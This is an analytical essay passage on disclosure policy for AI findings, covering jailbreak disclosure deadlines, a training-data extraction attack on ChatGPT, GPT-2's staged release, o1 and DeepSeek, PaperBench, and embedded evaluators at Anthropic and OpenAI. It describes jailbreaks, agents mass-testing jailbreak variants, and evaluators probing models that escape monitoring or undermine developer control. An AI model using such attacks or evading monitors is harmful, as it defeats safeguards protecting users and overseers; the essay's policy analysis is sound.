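A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can retrain it or filter its inputs, and every user gets the change at once. The mean patching time in the exposure model used for software is then close to zero. Keeping the jailbreak secret can prevent most of the harm before the fix but almost none afterwards, because no unpatched copies remain. A private report with a deadline, followed by full publication, therefore suits this case even better than it suits most software.

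Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later, on 28 November. In a blog post about the paper, they warned that a company can block one attack without removing the weakness behind it, which in this case was that the model had memorised the text.

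Other researchers need the details of an attack to check the fix. If a new filter catches 95 percent of the attack's variants, and catches or misses each one independently, someone who tries 50 variants still has a 92 percent chance of getting one through. AI agents can write and test variants with little effort, so withholding the exact wording of a jailbreak gives little protection once people know what sort of attack works. Rediscovery is probably common too, since anyone with an account can experiment. Both points favour a short disclosure deadline, which the developer of a hosted model can usually meet.

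### Flaws that many models share

Developers train their models on similar data by similar methods, so a flaw in one model often appears in others. A finder who tells one company and publishes as soon as it has a fix may expose the users of all the rest. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, gave this as a reason for building a shared system for reporting AI flaws. They made three proposals:

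- Researchers should use a standard report form and follow agreed rules while testing.
- Each AI company should run a broad disclosure programme and promise not to take legal action against people who test its models in good faith.
- A shared service should pass each report to every organisation that the flaw may affect, much as CERT/CC does for software.

Open-weight models make the third proposal more useful but harder to carry out. A developer can release a corrected version but can't change the copies already downloaded. How much secrecy helps depends on who is running the model. Attackers who run their own copy can train its refusals away, so hiding one jailbreak from them achieves little. But if a company uses the model to read its customers' messages, an attacker could send a message that exploits the flaw. The company is then the victim, and it needs enough detail about the flaw to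 limit what the model can do. Nobody has a list of these companies, because anyone can download such a model without registering. CERT/CC had the same trouble working out whom to notify about flawed classifiers. Past a certain point, publication is the only way to reach the companies affected.

Locksmiths faced this problem before AI developers did. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts how a researcher showed in 2003 that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible for publishing, but publication was normal in the researcher's field, computer security. Delaying publication would have protected buildings only if their owners had changed the locks in the meantime, which they were unlikely to do without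 knowing about the flaw.

Some of what Longpre and colleagues proposed now exists. AI companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. Signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 working days unless publishing would materially increase a serious risk. This exception could cover many of the most important findings, but companies at least have to justify a longer delay.

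Companies have sometimes required more secrecy in their bounty programs. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeated all of GPT-5's biological safeguards in a set test, and applicants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings. If the same jailbreak worked on a competitor's model, the finder apparently had no right to warn the competitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had announced in March 2025 that its members would share information about vulnerabilities with one another. All its members were American companies at the time, so the agreement left out Chinese open-weight developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot. It also gave outside researchers no way to send a single report to every developer.

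### GPT-2

A developer has no flaw to patch when its concern is what a model as a whole can do. OpenAI was in this position in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the decision, lists fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media among the company's concerns.

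OpenAI called this a staged release. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

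On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, ended the delay early by releasing their own version of the largest model, trained with about $50,000 of free cloud computing. This was 189 days after OpenAI's announcement and 75 days before OpenAI published the full model. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the students wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. Gokaslan also objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

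The replication shows that two capable students could match the model a little over six months after OpenAI announced it. It is weaker evidence that a spammer could have done the same, because the students knew machine learning well and had computing that somebody else paid for. But a spammer needed neither once the students released their copy, so withholding a model protects people only until someone able to replicate it publishes their version.

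It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse before it released the larger models, which could mean that the delay worked or that the models weren't much use to criminals anyway. The delay did have the more modest benefit of giving OpenAI and its research partners nine months to study the smaller versions.

Staged release can also fail through a leak, even if no one reconstructs the withheld material. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. No patch makes leaked weights less useful, so people can keep using them indefinitely.

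### Whether software's lessons carry over

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their arguments from software security. OpenAI described the staged release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. Its critics replied that attackers would build their own models anyway, that defenders learn by studying such models, and that security through obscurity fails. A team at the University of Washington gave these reasons for publishing Grover, a model designed to generate fake news. Richard Socher of Salesforce gave similar reasons for releasing a text generator in full.

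Shevlane and Dafoe argue that these claims may be true of software but not of AI. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than in computer security. Their reasons are relevant to each of the four premises of the argument for withholding.

Some scholars accept that a state running a disinformation campaign might employ people who could rebuild a text generator whose details were withheld. But they say that researchers should consider everyone who might misuse a result, and most of those people have far less talent and computing power than a state. They also refuse to count the chance that another scientist will soon publish the same result, and say that a researcher should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow.

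That is a sensible way to choose a norm, but a poor way to predict what one delay will achieve. OpenAI could not make two students at Brown follow its rule. Someone deciding whether to withhold a result this month has to estimate how soon others will publish it, whether or not they should.

Shevlane and Dafoe observe that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A new idea helps experts who had narrowly missed it, code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and trained weights help those who can't afford the computing power to train a model.

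AI agents change how many people could use a published idea for an attack but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Someone who could never have turned a paper into a working program can now ask an agent to try. A paper without code is therefore useful to more would-be attackers than it was in 2020, and withholding only the code does less to stop them. Agents also make independent discovery easier, so withholding the idea itself is less useful too.

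Shevlane and Dafoe's central argument is that defenders can fix software flaws more easily than they can prevent many misuses of AI. They say a software patch is usually quick to write, removes the flaw completely and spreads easily, although the evidence on patching speed suggests that they are too optimistic. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits instead. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update cannot change.

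One of the Grover team's main points was that publishing a generator can help people build a detector. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that an attacker can use the detector too. When Grover's developers discarded the articles their detector caught, the detector was less accurate on the rest unless they retrained it on many new examples. Even a detector that worked perfectly in a laboratory might require someone to monitor private telephone calls.

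This argument counts against secrecy as well as publication. If defenders can do little with the details, they can also do little with a delay, so withholding the details only postpones the harm. A delay reduces harm only if people use the time to change their habits, for instance by ringing back before they transfer money, and they are unlikely to do that without knowing why. By Shevlane and Dafoe's own reasoning, it may be best to announce what a convincing voice imitator can do but withhold how to make one.

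Findings about AI systems now differ less from software vulnerabilities than they used to. In 2019 people worried mostly about fake text, but several of the most serious findings of 2026 concern models that write exploits. Defenders can patch the vulnerabilities those exploits target, so the comparison with software fits fairly well for these findings.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately consider only some of the costs of withholding research. They compare the misuse that publication encourages with the misuse it prevents, and leave out scientific progress, economic benefits and public oversight of AI companies. They call their analysis one input to a decision. They also suggest that publication often adds little for defenders, because a company such as Facebook employs enough AI researchers to discover most things itself. This argument is weaker for defenders that lack AI researchers, such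 as schools and small banks.

### o1 and DeepSeek

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, said that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Its graphs showed that o1 did better with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, giving competitive advantage as one reason.

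The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a model similar to OpenAI's o1 on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI announced o1. On 20 January 2025 it released the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper describing its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for o1. OpenAI's method, or one that worked equally well, had stayed out of public view for 130 days. Moonshot published an account of a comparable model in the same week.

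DeepSeek may have partly rediscovered the method rather than reconstructed it, because it had already used reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics in a February 2024 paper. Even so, every competitor learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked on a large scale, much as cryptographers learned from Google's announcement about its hidden circuits that an attack needing fewer resources existed. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If that is right, DeepSeek got some of what it needed from the product itself, which a company can't hide while selling it.

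R1's paper made the next replication much faster. Within days, a small team at the University of California, Berkeley reported reproducing the central effect for less than $30, in a small model that solved number puzzles. Reproducing the effect in a toy model is far easier than matching o1, so the two delays aren't directly comparable. But the Berkeley team also had a published method to follow, while DeepSeek had only an announcement and some graphs.

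Delaying publication of a training method postpones the day when other developers, including those with fewer safeguards, have equally capable models. Unlike a delay in disclosing a software vulnerability, it doesn't give anyone time to install a patch. The delay helps safety only to the extent that someone uses the time to prepare. Competitors need the details to catch up, but safety researchers also need them to find out whether a method teaches a model to deceive or to hide its reasoning. Companies also have a commercial motive to keep such methods secret, so outsiders can seldom tell how much of the secrecy is for safety.

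### Rebuilding research from a paper

There would be little point in withholding a published method's code if AI agents could carry out the method without it. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could do this with 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. Each agent had to write all the code for a paper's experiments and run them. It could search the internet but couldn't look at the original code. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to break the task into 8,316 small requirements, and another model graded the results.

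The best agent in the main test, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent in April 2025. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 percent, or 24.4 percent when the researchers stopped it from finishing early. These scores average partial credit across 20 papers, so an agent could score 21 percent without fully reproducing any of them. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4 percent in the best of three attempts after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6 percent. o1 was ahead at first but made little progress after its first hour.

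Papers often leave out details that readers need, so Starace and colleagues gave the agents clarifications from the papers' authors, which an outsider might not have. An author could leave such gaps on purpose to slow people down without withholding the whole method, but honest researchers would run into them too.

Scores have risen since then, at least on writing the code. On a shorter version of *PaperBench*, which grades the code without checking that it produces the right results, o1 scored 43.4 percent. DeepCode, a system from the University of Hong Kong, reached 73.5 percent later in 2025. Both figures predate the leading models of 2026, one of which matched a published biological tool in the ReproBAIT test when given only an abstract. Newer models may have seen the original code in training, since the code for almost all 20 *PaperBench* papers is online.

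An attempt to reproduce a paper with o1 cost about $400 in model fees, while the same work would take a human expert several days at least. At that price, an outsider can afford many failed attempts. Publishing a paper is therefore close to publishing the code if the method needs only modest computing. But if the method requires thousands of expensive processors, an outsider whose agent writes the code still needs the machines to run it.

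### Measurements of what a model can do

Publishing a measurement of a model's capabilities usually helps attackers less than publishing a method does. If the model is still private, attackers can't use it, but defenders learn what to expect when similar models become available. For example, Anthropic's experiments with Mythos Preview showed browser developers that a fix visible for 19 days was dangerous, and few readers of the results had access to the model. If the model is already open-weight, attackers can test it themselves with some computing power, so withholding the measurement mainly keeps their potential targets from learning about the danger.

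A short delay can still be worthwhile if the measurement exposes a problem that a particular party can fix. Epoch AI's team, for example, told Mozilla about an unpublished Firefox flaw it found while testing GLM 5.3. A delay can also let a developer add safeguards before releasing a model, but waiting protects almost nobody when neither reason applies.

Other researchers need a lot of detail to check a measurement. A claim that a model "can build exploits" means little without knowing how many attempts it made, how many failed and what help it received. Researchers may also want the test questions, but biology questions can be dangerous, and any question loses its value as a test if it ends up in training data. The sensible arrangement is to publish the score and the procedure, and to share dangerous questions privately with other evaluators.

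Outsiders can't make such measurements on models that a company keeps to itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, explains that the company can't release everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company can't veto them. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions.

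A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to undermine their developers' control, and METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. Transluce will review those tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their terms in detail. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo Research's statements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

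| Evaluator | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can still tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Non-public information, but not METR's overall conclusions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; employees' remarks that nobody has confirmed | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm a remark |
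| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information; all results about models used only inside OpenAI | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Whether a delay in publication is reasonable depends on what the evaluator has found. If Apollo Research discovers a way for a model to escape monitoring, OpenAI can use a few weeks to improve the monitor. If Apollo instead concludes that OpenAI's tests are poor, a delay gives OpenAI time to improve them but doesn't prevent any attacks in the meantime.

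Critics have focused more on what the evaluators will be able to see, which limits what they can publish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

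### Evidence that nobody else can read

The first large test of these rules came three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

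METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A redaction rule can therefore seem narrow because it protects an evaluator's conclusions, yet still allow the removal of most of what supports them. Redactions do not always take away this much. In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR judged that the public lost little understanding from five redactions.

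The difference is probably due to the subject. Anthropic told METR that the November redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Evidence that a company's research is speeding up can also show competitors how to speed up theirs. If the company keeps a training method secret for this reason, others cannot check the measurement, even if the measurement itself would be safe to publish.

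A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The refusal is notable because Parliament does not compete with Anthropic, although documents given to a committee can leak or become public.

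Small differences in wording can change how much readers learn from a published finding. In August, Anthropic published a report saying that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and although the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement wasn't false, but readers couldn't have known how close the figure was to two.

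Other researchers can't correct mistakes in evidence they never see. Readers can detect the sign error in Arora and colleagues' estimate of attacks on published flaws only because the paper includes the averages behind it. Trail of Bits could find the bugs in Google's checking program only because Google had published it. METR may have made no such mistake, but a second opinion would be especially useful because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it.

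Checking whether METR weighed ambiguous evidence well takes another group of experts with the same access and the freedom to disagree in public. A zero-knowledge proof of the kind Google used wouldn't be enough, because it lets a computer check whether a secret circuit gives the right answers, and no program can check the quality of METR's judgement. Transluce's agreement partly provides such a check, since the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, but the committee belongs to the organisation under review. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.
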